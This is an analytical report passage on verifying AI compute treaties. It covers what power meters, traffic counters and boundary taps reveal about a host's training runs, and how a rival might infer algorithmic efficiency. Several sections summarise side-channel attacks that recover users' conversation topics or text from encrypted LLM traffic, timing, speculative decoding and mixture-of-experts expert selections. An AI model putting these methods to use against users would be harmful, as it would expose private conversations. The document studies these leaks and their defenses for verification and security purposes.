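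Such plants can also be detected by their air pollution. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument that measures air pollution over the United States every hour, and found that emissions rose as the gas plant supplying Colossus 2 increased its output. Pollution is an uncertain measure of power, however, because emissions per megawatt-hour depend on the turbines and their filters. At this plant, emissions were far higher than the researchers had expected from its permit.

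In the worked example, the 71,000 H100s would need about 104 megawatts of IT power by Epoch AI's formula. An outsider who estimated that power to within a factor of 1.4 would put the number of chips between 51,000 and 100,000. If the outsider also knew that the chips had trained one model for 90 days, the same range of useful rates as before would give an estimate of 1.2 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The range from the meter, 1.4 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, was only slightly narrower.

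But the outsider would have had to guess the 90-day figure. Satellite images can date a building's construction much more easily than the start of a training run, and Epoch AI warns that one site may run many jobs at once or serve several customers. Epoch often cannot identify those customers. Its database also covered only an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent, and smaller sites are the hardest to find.

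For a large, well-documented site, most of the extra information leaked by an uncalibrated energy meter would be about when the chips were working and how hard. A calibrated meter would leak more. If the V100 experiment's error of about 13 percent held for a whole site, the verifier would know the host's compute far more precisely than an outsider, whose highest estimate in this example is almost three times the lowest.

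## What traffic between machines reveals

From power readings, a verifier can infer products of quantities, such as active parameters times batch size, but many models fit the same product. Traffic counters measure how many bytes machines send to one another, which in a training run depends directly on the model's size.

If the host encrypts all its traffic, or the taps release only hashes, the verifier may still have the metadata, meaning the size and time of each transfer and which machines sent and received it. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the networks used for training, a training site's backend network carries exchanges between accelerators working on the same job, and its frontend network carries training data, checkpoints and logs.

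### The size of the gradient exchange

In data parallelism, an all-reduce sums the gradients across copies of a model. Each parameter has one gradient, so the amount of data exchanged is proportional to the model's size.

A common method is the ring all-reduce. The d copies form a circle, and each divides its gradients into d equal pieces. In each of the first d − 1 rounds, every copy sends one piece to the next copy, which adds it to its own. Each copy then holds the finished sum for one piece, and another d − 1 rounds pass the finished sums around the circle. For a model with N parameters and b bytes per gradient,

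bytes sent by each copy = 2 × (d − 1) ÷ d × N × b

bytes sent in total = 2 × (d − 1) × N × b

A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of gradients at 2 bytes each. With 64 copies of the model, each copy sends about 276 gigabytes per iteration, for a total of 17.6 terabytes.

A copy of this size needs several accelerators. If the job splits 2,048 accelerators among 64 copies, each copy has 32, and each accelerator sends about 8.6 gigabytes. It exchanges gradients only with the 63 accelerators that hold the same part of the model in the other copies.

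A verifier with a counter on every link could trace these exchanges and find that each group has 64 members. Dividing 2,048 by 64 gives 32 accelerators per copy, and multiplying 32 by 8.6 gigabytes gives the 276 gigabytes that one copy sends. The formula then gives 70 billion parameters. The number of copies hardly affects the formula's result, because each copy sends almost twice the size of its gradients whether there are 64 copies or 640.

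If the verifier has only the site's total of 17.6 terabytes, it can work out that (d − 1) × N is about 4.4 trillion. That fits 64 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, but also 16 copies of a model with 294 billion parameters or 128 copies of one with 35 billion.

A site total may also include much larger flows. According to *UB-Mesh* (2025), a proposal for a data-center network, about 97 percent of training traffic comes from tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, which divides a passage's tokens among chips. Other kinds typically make up less than 2 percent. If the gradient exchange were 2 percent of the traffic, the 17.6 terabytes would be part of a total of about 880 terabytes, and a 2 percent error in estimating the rest would be about as large as the gradient exchange itself.

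Tensor parallelism's share of the traffic varies with the model and how the developer divides it. *Rail-only* (2023), which calculates transfer sizes from a model's settings, puts the share at over 75 percent. Most of this traffic stays inside a server, from 80 to more than 95 percent in the training patterns modelled in *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025). A verifier would therefore learn more from the total traffic between servers than from the total across all links, but still wouldn't know the number of copies.

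Slow byte counters would protect the host less than slow power meters do, because a byte counter adds up all the traffic that passes. If a link's counter reports once an hour and the job completes 3,600 iterations in that hour, dividing the hour's total by 3,600 still gives 8.6 gigabytes per iteration.

### Variations on the exchange

Many developers save memory by *sharding*, where each copy stores only part of the data that all the copies need. The optimizer, for example, keeps running averages of the gradients. If each copy stores these averages for only its own share of the weights, it needs the summed gradients for only that share. It updates those weights and sends them to the other copies. The total traffic is the same as in a ring all-reduce if weights and gradients take up the same number of bytes.

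If the copies shard the weights too, each has to collect the missing weights before the forward pass and usually again for the backward pass, which increases traffic by half. In-network reduction reduces traffic because the switches add up the gradients, so each copy sends its gradients once and receives the sum.

| Method | Bytes sent per iteration | In the example | Size inferred by a verifier that assumed a plain ring |
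|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 2(d − 1)Nb | 17.6 terabytes | 70 billion |
| Sharded optimizer | 2(d − 1)Nb | 17.6 terabytes | 70 billion |
| Sharded optimizer and weights | 3(d − 1)Nb | 26.5 terabytes | 105 billion |
| In-network reduction | dNb | 9.0 terabytes | 36 billion |

The traffic's timing and endpoints would often show which method the host uses. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a tool for predicting training performance, lists no exchange during the forward pass for ordinary data parallelism, so model-sized traffic during that pass would suggest sharded weights. With in-network reduction, the gradients go to a switch instead of another accelerator.

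If the weights are sharded, traffic could also reveal the model's depth. Training software usually collects the weights for one layer, or a small group of layers, at a time, so the verifier could count the bursts of traffic. It would need to account for repeated collections. If the copies collected the weights again for each of eight micro-batches but exchanged gradients only once, total traffic would rise to about 150 terabytes.

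The number format is harder to infer from metadata. If the host used 4 bytes per gradient and the verifier assumed 2, the verifier would estimate the model to be twice its true size.

### Recognizing traffic from metadata

These calculations require the verifier to distinguish gradient exchanges from other transfers without reading their contents. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is possible on a commercial platform that rents out GPUs. The platform's operator wants to diagnose slow training jobs, but its tenants keep their configurations private. Much like a verifier, the operator must work from records of when each transfer started, how long it took, how large it was, and which machines and switches it involved.

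The software first groups GPUs that communicate with one another. Switches cannot detect tensor-parallel traffic inside a server, so the software then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. It found 19 training jobs in one minute of records covering 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers checked the result with the tenants.

It then uses the gaps between transfers to divide the record into iterations. Within an iteration, pipeline transfers between two GPUs all have the same size, while gradient exchanges come in several sizes. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, using this difference classified 96 percent of communicating pairs correctly from one minute of data. If one GPU exchanges gradients with a second, and the second with a third, all three must belong to the same group, and correcting the classifications on this basis raised accuracy to 100 percent.

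Jiang and colleagues also reconstructed when each GPU was computing and when it was communicating. For a job with 1,024 GPUs, their timeline was within 0.3 percent of the training software's records. A verifier with this data would not need a power meter to find the cadence.

All the evaluated jobs came from the operator's own organization, and the software had a map of which GPUs were in which server. A treaty verifier could probably get such a map from the host's declaration. Jiang and colleagues did not estimate any model's size, but their method finds the groups and their records include the transfer sizes, and these are the main inputs to the calculation above. Calculating model size from them remains a derivation, since no one seems to have published a test of it.

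### Width and experts

Pipeline transfers are much smaller than gradient exchanges, but they carry information about the model's *hidden width*, the number of values that represent each token as it passes between layers. For each micro-batch, one stage of the pipeline sends the next

transfer size = tokens in the micro-batch × hidden width × bytes per value

The backward pass returns gradients of the same size. With 8,192 tokens, a width of 8,192 and 2 bytes per value, each transfer is 134 megabytes. Transfers would be the same size with 4,096 tokens and a width of 16,384, or with 16,384 tokens and a width of 4,096.

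The parameter count can help the verifier choose between these. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and between 60 and 100 layers would have a width between about 7,600 and 9,900, so 8,192 is the only candidate that fits. The verifier would also have to know whether the accelerators in a server divide each transfer among themselves, since eight links might each carry an eighth of it.

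Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic when their experts are on different machines. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called the router chooses k experts for each token. The token's values go to those experts and the results come back, so a forward pass through the layer sends about 2 × k × hidden width × bytes per value for every token. Dividing this by the pipeline transfer for the same token gives 2 × k per layer. If a stage with five of these layers sends 80 times as much expert traffic as pipeline traffic, the model uses about eight experts per token.

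This estimate would often be too low. Some of the chosen experts may be on the same machine as the token, so no transfer is needed, and software may send a token only once to a machine that holds several of its experts. Some developers also shrink each value to one byte before sending it.

### Combining traffic with power

Gradient traffic gives the total number of parameters a run trains. The iteration time, read from the power trace, gives the product of active parameters and tokens per step, but not either one separately. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, the active and total parameter counts are the same, so dividing the product by the total gives the batch size in tokens.

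For a mixture-of-experts model, the verifier needs another measurement. If the traffic implies 600 billion total parameters and the power trace implies that active parameters times tokens per step equals 6 × 10^17, the model could have 40 billion active parameters and train on 15 million tokens per step, or have 20 billion and train on 30 million.

A count of tokens per iteration would settle the number of active parameters, and traffic on the frontend network may provide one. If each token arrives as a 4-byte number and the job takes in 60 megabytes per iteration, the batch has 15 million tokens and the model has 40 billion active parameters. This method fails if the host copies the dataset to local disks in advance or trains on images. The verifier could then use the traffic between pipeline stages instead. The forward traffic between two stages, summed over every copy of the model for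 a whole iteration, equals tokens per step × hidden width × bytes per value.

The power reading is the least certain part. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that large training runs use between 40 and 70 percent of their chips' peak computing speed, so a verifier that guessed this share wrong could mistake 70 billion active parameters for 40 billion. The error wouldn't affect the estimate of total parameters, because the number of bytes in an exchange doesn't depend on how efficiently the chips compute.

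Mixture-of-experts models also complicate the traffic calculation. Copies of the model often share one set of experts, so the experts' gradients go to fewer copies than the other gradients do. The verifier would have to identify both groups, calculate the traffic for each, and add the results.

Every step of this combination is derived. If it works, multiplying the batch size by the number of iterations would also give the number of training tokens, and the verifier would know the scale of the run in more detail than from either instrument alone.

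### Links inside a server

Taps on the links between accelerators in one server would show the tensor-parallel traffic that doesn't pass through the network switches. In a common version of tensor parallelism, the chips exchange results twice per layer in the forward pass, so a verifier with precise timing could count the layers.

The published attacks on these links have a more modest aim. Two of them concern NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) identified applications from the congestion they caused on a shared link, without needing special permissions. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) extended this to NVIDIA's performance counters, which count all traffic on the link, including traffic from other users' programs.

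In *NVBleed*, a spy program ran on one GPU while the target application used the others. The spy program read the counters and timed its own small transfers, which took longer when the link was busy. The researchers recorded 18 applications 50 times each. Eight were simulations of molecules, and ten were neural networks in training, including the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50.

With two GPUs, the best classifier scored 97.8 percent on a measure that combines missed cases and false matches. Scores fell as the target spread over more GPUs. With eight, the best scores were 85 percent on a Google cloud machine and 91 percent on a local server. Without the counters, the best scores were 73 and 82 percent.

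Unlike the single-chip attacks, this experiment recorded training. The results fit the all-reduce formula, since networks of different sizes exchange different amounts of gradient data. VGG16, another of the ten, has more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50. But the classifier only had to recognize applications that were already recorded, on hardware with the first two generations of NVLink. The researchers left the recovery of layer settings to future work. A treaty counter would have an easier task than the spy program because it would read byte counts directly.

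### The site boundary

A counter at the edge of the site misses the traffic between accelerators and mainly registers the service that the host provides to customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a plan for taps at the boundary, estimates that streaming an answer one token at a time adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token. A site that sent out 1 gigabyte of such answers a second would be producing about 5 million tokens a second. At $10 per million tokens, that would be $50 a second, or $4.3 million a day.

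The conversion depends on how many tokens each message contains. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) estimated this number for 28 commercial language models. Many sent one token per message, but one Google model sent about 56, so a gigabyte of its traffic would carry roughly 25 times as many tokens. A verifier could find the right figure by becoming a customer. It would be harder to account for tokens that never leave the site, such as reasoning that the host hides from users.

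Traffic across the boundary could also reveal a model's size. When a developer finishes training and copies the model to the sites that will serve it, the transfer contains all the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight is a 140-gigabyte file, which takes about 11 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Encryption leaves the size almost unchanged. Other large files also cross the boundary, but a series of equal-sized transfers to every serving site would stand out. This method also rests on arithmetic and has not been tested.

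The verifier learns less about the model from response timing. Timing may show how fast the host generates tokens and whether it uses shortcuts to do so, but any paying customer can measure the same thing, so this adds little leakage. Total service volume does add leakage, because no single customer can observe it.

### What response timing shows about users

Response timing and message sizes reveal much more about what users discuss than about the model. A rival state could learn about the host's customers, who have not agreed to the treaty, even if it learned nothing new about the model.

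Encryption hides the text of an answer but preserves the length of each message, apart from a small constant. In a streamed answer, the message lengths therefore follow the lengths of the tokens. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether this pattern is enough to identify a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to every model, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the encrypted messages and tested them on versions not in the training data.

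A classifier scores 100 percent if it finds every target conversation with no false alarms. According to the paper's text, classifiers scored above 98 percent on 17 of the 28 models, but the results table lists only 13 at 98 percent or higher. Scores were 82 to 84 percent for Google's models and 71 to 78 percent for Amazon's. Message sizes usually revealed more than timing did.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the attack would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because the paper's figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,300 unrelated questions, and a single false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision from 100 percent to about 4 percent. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting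 the projection conservatively.

The researchers tested three defenses. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered the attack's score against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Injecting fake messages lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 percent but required two to three times as much traffic. Adding random padding to Microsoft's version of the same model lowered the score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Grouping worked much better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed answers.

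Techniques that speed up a model can leak information about users. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together, so predictable text arrives faster. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, reprints the abstracts of two papers on such leaks. In one, Carlini and Nasr used response timing to identify topics, such as medical advice or coding, with over 90 percent precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish specific messages or infer the user's language.

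The other paper, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was between 78 and 100 percent for four versions of speculative decoding when the model's answers varied little. With more random answers, it ranged from 24 to 99.6 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

These attacks need data on the individual messages in one conversation, so they could not work from a treaty counter that reports only the site's total bytes every few seconds. They could work from a tap that records the size, time and endpoints of every message. Internet providers and governments along the route can already collect such records for some users, but a tap at the site's boundary would collect them for everyone the site serves.

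### Expert selections

Mixture-of-experts models create another risk to users, because the router's choice of experts depends on the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tested how much of the text someone could recover from those choices alone.

The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that selects 4 of 32 experts for each token in each of its 24 layers. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through it in passages of 32 tokens, recorded which experts it selected, and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from those selections. The second network recovered 91.2 percent of the tokens exactly on new passages. A simpler network that considered each token separately recovered 63.1 percent.

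Each layer uses one of 35,960 possible sets of four experts. Each selection carries at most about 15 bits of information, so 24 layers carry at most 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp's measurements lower that ceiling to 206 bits because the model uses some sets more often than others. The true figure is even lower because selections in different layers are related. But picking one token from the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the selections can lose a lot of information and still identify the token.

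Nuriyev and Kulp started with the complete list of selections rather than extracting it from a physical signal. *MoEcho* (2025) provides evidence that extraction is possible. It used four side channels in processors and GPUs to track which experts were running, and recovered users' inputs and the model's responses. But that attack worked on the hardware itself rather than through a network tap.

If a model's experts sit on different machines, network traffic could reveal which experts are selected, as Nuriyev and Kulp point out. If each machine holds one expert, the destination of a transfer identifies the expert. But a busy service processes tokens from many users together, so the size of a transfer would show how many tokens went to an expert but not which ones. The attack would be more practical when the service has few users or sends each token separately.

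The verifier would also need examples of text paired with the selections it produces. If the host offers the model to the public, the verifier could collect these examples by submitting its own prompts and recording the traffic they cause. It could not do this with a model still in training. If the verifier somehow obtained both the selections and the examples for a training run, it would recover the host's training data instead of users' conversations. But training batches contain millions of tokens, which makes the selections for any one token even harder to isolate.

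## Inferring a rival's algorithmic efficiency

Once a company releases a model, anyone can measure how well it does on standard tests, known as benchmarks. A verifier that also knows how much computing went into the model can estimate the host's *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. For comparison, it needs a company on its own side that trains similar models and knows what they cost, called the reference developer here. Then

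efficiency ratio = compute the reference developer would need for an equally capable model ÷ compute the host used

Suppose the reference developer would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP to match the host's model, and the meters indicate that the host used 5 × 10^25. The ratio is 4, so the host seems to get the same capability from a quarter of the compute.

This calculation would still work with a meter that reported less often, because the compute estimate requires only total energy, but the total could be less accurate. A 90-day run could overlap with four monthly readings, which cover about 120 days. A verifier that counted all four would overestimate the run's energy by about a third if the site's power use stayed constant.

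### Turning benchmark scores into compute

The reference developer has probably never trained a model exactly as capable as the host's, so the verifier has to estimate what one would cost. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to do this. They first put models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

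score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can compare two models that have no test in common. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

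Ho and colleagues then relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. The value of k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models in each generation the same way but at different sizes. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

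Suppose the reference developer's own best model has a capability of 2.30 and took 10^26 FLOP, while the host's model has a capability of 2.42. To match it, the reference developer would need

10^26 × exp((2.42 − 2.30) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The three Llama generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put this figure between 1.8 and 2.7 × 10^26. The uncertainty grows quickly with the gap between the models. If they were 0.5 apart, the reference developer would need between 12 and 65 times the compute of its own model. The verifier should therefore choose a reference model close to the host's in capability. It could also replace the Llama values with the reference developer's private data on how its models improve with compute.

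Errors in the capability scores also affect the compute estimate. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index applies the same approach to 41 benchmarks, on a different scale. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 at its medium setting scores 150. A rough comparison with the capabilities listed by Ho and colleagues suggests that one point corresponds to about 25 percent more compute. A two-point error would then change the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

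A single capability number also obscures differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. A host that prepared its model for the tests in the index would look more efficient than it is. So would a host whose model reasons for a long time before answering, because this raises scores by using more computing when the model is run, which the ratio doesn't count.

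### What the ratio measures

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimates to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth in output that extra labor and capital do not explain. The efficiency ratio is also a leftover, so it includes better training data, help from other models and measurement errors as well as better algorithms.

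The equation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Its experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. These runs were tiny by current standards, but if large runs behave similarly, a host with a fourfold advantage at 5 × 10^25 FLOP might have a larger or smaller one in its next model.

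### Converting a ratio into a lead

A fourfold advantage means more if developers take years to improve that much than if they do it in months. The lead in time is

lead in years = ln(efficiency ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

A yearly gain of 3 means that reaching a given capability takes a third as much compute as it did the year before. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and others, gives this as its central estimate for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. A later paper by Ho and colleagues estimates a gain of about 6 for the most capable models, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama generation is used to find k. It estimates about 9 for the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not they were the most capable.

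The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that works on AI risk, gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, MIRI found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute fell. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

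These figures describe *catch-up* progress, or how quickly the compute needed to repeat an earlier result falls. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier because later developers know the result is achievable and can train on the earlier model's output. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44 but did not change the median, and the reader withdrew that objection. The reader still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers of newer models are more likely to have prepared them for the benchmarks.

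| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range | Lead implied by a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms | 9 | 3 to 40 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, one researcher's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 7 months |
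| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 | 6 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | About 60 | As above | 4 months |

The same ratio could therefore mean a lead of four months or of more than a year, even if the verifier measured it perfectly. If the host released its model a year after the reference model, a ratio of 4 might mean only that the host kept up with the rest of the field. The reference developer can correct for this if it knows how much its own methods improved during that year.

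### The error budget

The ratio comes from multiplying and dividing uncertain quantities, so it is easiest to combine their errors as logarithms. A site meter measures the compute of the whole site, and the verifier has to estimate what share of it went into the model:

ln(ratio) = ln(reference compute) − ln(site compute) − ln(share that went into the model)

If the errors are independent, then

(ln of combined error)² = sum of (ln of each error)²

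where an error of 3 means that the true value could be three times higher or lower than the estimate.

Suppose the verifier's count of site compute is accurate to 10 percent, about what the best calibrated estimate achieved on two V100s. If the share is uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined error is a factor of 3.01, and a perfect meter would reduce it only to 3.00.

A factor of 3 is realistic because developers use much of their compute for other things. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Most of the rest would have gone to experiments, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and models the companies never released.

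These are shares of a company's spending, not of one site's computing. Denain and Wu point out that experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. A company may also reserve one site for its largest runs. A verifier that knew nothing about how the host used a site might guess that between 10 and 90 percent of the site's compute went into the model. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 30 percent, a factor of 3 from either end.

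In the example, 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be 30 percent of a site total of 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP. If the true share were 10 percent, the host would have used only 1.67 × 10^25 FLOP, and the ratio would be 12. If the share were 90 percent, the ratio would be 1.3. The same meter reading would therefore be consistent with either a large lead or a small one.

The share is hard to estimate because serving users can take up much of a site's energy, and the site may also have other tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents some of its data-center capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Reinforcement learning adds a different problem because it tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5 to 20 percent. A verifier that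 converted all the energy at the pre-training rate would probably overestimate the host's compute.

The verifier also has to count the same things for both developers. If it counted only the final training run for the reference developer, but included experiments and synthetic data for the host, it would underestimate the host's lead.

### Help from other models

Distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, can make a developer look more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example described in Epoch AI's newsletter, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities and needed about 3 percent of the compute. Savings are probably smaller for a model that has to do well at everything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy.

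If the host distilled its model from its own larger model, some of the larger model's compute arguably belongs in the calculation. The host may have trained that larger model at another site a year earlier. If the host distilled from a competitor's model instead, the ratio would partly measure how much it copied. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A verifier that ignored such copying could mistake it for a research breakthrough.

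Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but they acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled. A meter wouldn't show this either, because training on another model's answers involves the same arithmetic as training on any other text.

The table combines these errors for the example. The figures for attribution and distillation are rough judgments. Treating the distillation error as symmetric is a simplification, because distillation can only make the host look more efficient.

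| Source of error | Error factor | Combined error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute count from a calibrated meter | 1.1 | 4.03 |
| Share of site compute that went into the model | 3 | 2.37 |
| Distillation from other models | 2 | 3.36 |
| Capability scores | 1.6 | 3.73 |
| Effect of compute on capability (k) | 1.2 | 3.99 |
| All together | 4.04 | |

The estimated ratio is 4, but the combined error is about a factor of 4, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 16. The verifier therefore could not rule out that the host has no lead.

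### Separating the runs

A verifier could improve its estimate much more by learning which energy belonged to which run than by using a more accurate energy meter, which would barely help. If it could reduce the error in the share from 3 to 1.3, the combined error would fall to about 2.5 and the plausible ratios would range from 1.6 to 10, so it could be fairly confident that the host was ahead.

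Finer readings from other instruments could help separate training runs. A change in the training cadence may show when one run ended and another began, and traffic records can show which accelerators worked on the same job. If the verifier could also work out the number of active parameters and training tokens from traffic, it could calculate a run's compute without energy data. Averaging power readings therefore doesn't prevent the efficiency calculation, but it can keep the result imprecise by making runs harder to separate.

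The treaty itself might undo that protection. Suppose it limits the compute of each training run and the verifier's analysts see the declared figure for every run. The host would then have told them how much compute each run used, and the meters would only confirm that the totals add up. The analysts would learn much less if they saw only whether each run stayed under the limit.

A verifier could also measure changes in efficiency more reliably than its level. If the host put the same unknown share of a site's compute into two successive models, any error in the verifier's estimate of that share would affect both ratios equally and cancel out when the verifier compared them. The same goes for any constant error in the meter. But the comparison would be misleading if the host changed how it used the site, for example by doing much more reinforcement learning for the second model.

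### One model or a better developer

Even an accurate ratio for one model may be weak evidence about its developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models from 2022 to 2025. It used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer.

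They did find lasting differences between developers. They estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. But even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

If this variation is log-normal, one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3, so a single ratio of 4 is within the ordinary variation between one company's models. Averaging over ten models would reduce the error from this source to a factor of about 1.6, but few developers release ten large models in the time a treaty might take to negotiate. Some of the variation may be measurement error, since the study relied on one main benchmark.

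According to Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. It is more plausible that some developers use extra compute to make up for less efficient methods than that algorithms became five times as efficient in a month, a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year. A verifier that used Grok 4 as its reference would find that many rivals had a lead in algorithmic efficiency.

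### The value of knowing that a better method exists

A rival could learn from the ratio that a way to train a model with less compute probably exists, but not how it works. The saving might come from the network's design, the training data, the reinforcement learning or several small improvements. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that better data may explain much of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. Neither a power meter nor a byte counter would show how a developer selected its data.

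This knowledge could still influence research. If the reference developer normally uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP on such a model, a method four times as efficient would save 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on each run. If the developer saw a 10 percent chance of finding such a method, it could justify using up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the search, counting the savings from only one run. If news of the host's success raised that chance to 30 percent, the developer could justify using three times as much.

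This effect has precedents. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in seven months. But these teams had more to go on than a number, because they knew what kind of system they were trying to build and some details were public.

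Finding the method could also still take a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a rival could not find them with small experiments. Denain and Wu's figures support this, since MiniMax and Z.ai still used most of their research compute for work other than final runs, even though they could learn from leading companies. An efficiency ratio would help a rival much less than the details a departing employee could provide.

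Intelligence agencies might value the ratio more than researchers would. An agency that knew how many chips a rival was installing at a new site could use the ratio to predict how capable the resulting models would be. Repeated measurements would also show how fast the rival's efficiency was improving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could cause progress to keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the model's other inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so even rough measurements from a leading developer could have strategic value.

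The ratio could also affect negotiations over limits on compute. If both sides accepted a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a host with a fourfold advantage could train a model that the reference developer would need 4 × 10^26 FLOP to match. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, the difference in capability is about 0.23, or five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A rival that knew this could demand a lower limit for the host or refuse an equal one. A host with a ratio below 1 would worry that its rival would see how much it depended on having more chips.

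Limits may have to change over time for the same reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a threshold has to fall if dangerous models become possible with less compute. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after a year if efficiency tripled, or to about 1.7 × 10^24 if it rose 60-fold. The parties therefore have a legitimate reason to want efficiency data, and a host might agree to disclose some of it. Agreeing on a shared industry-wide estimate would still be safer than letting each side calculate the other's ratio from meter readings.

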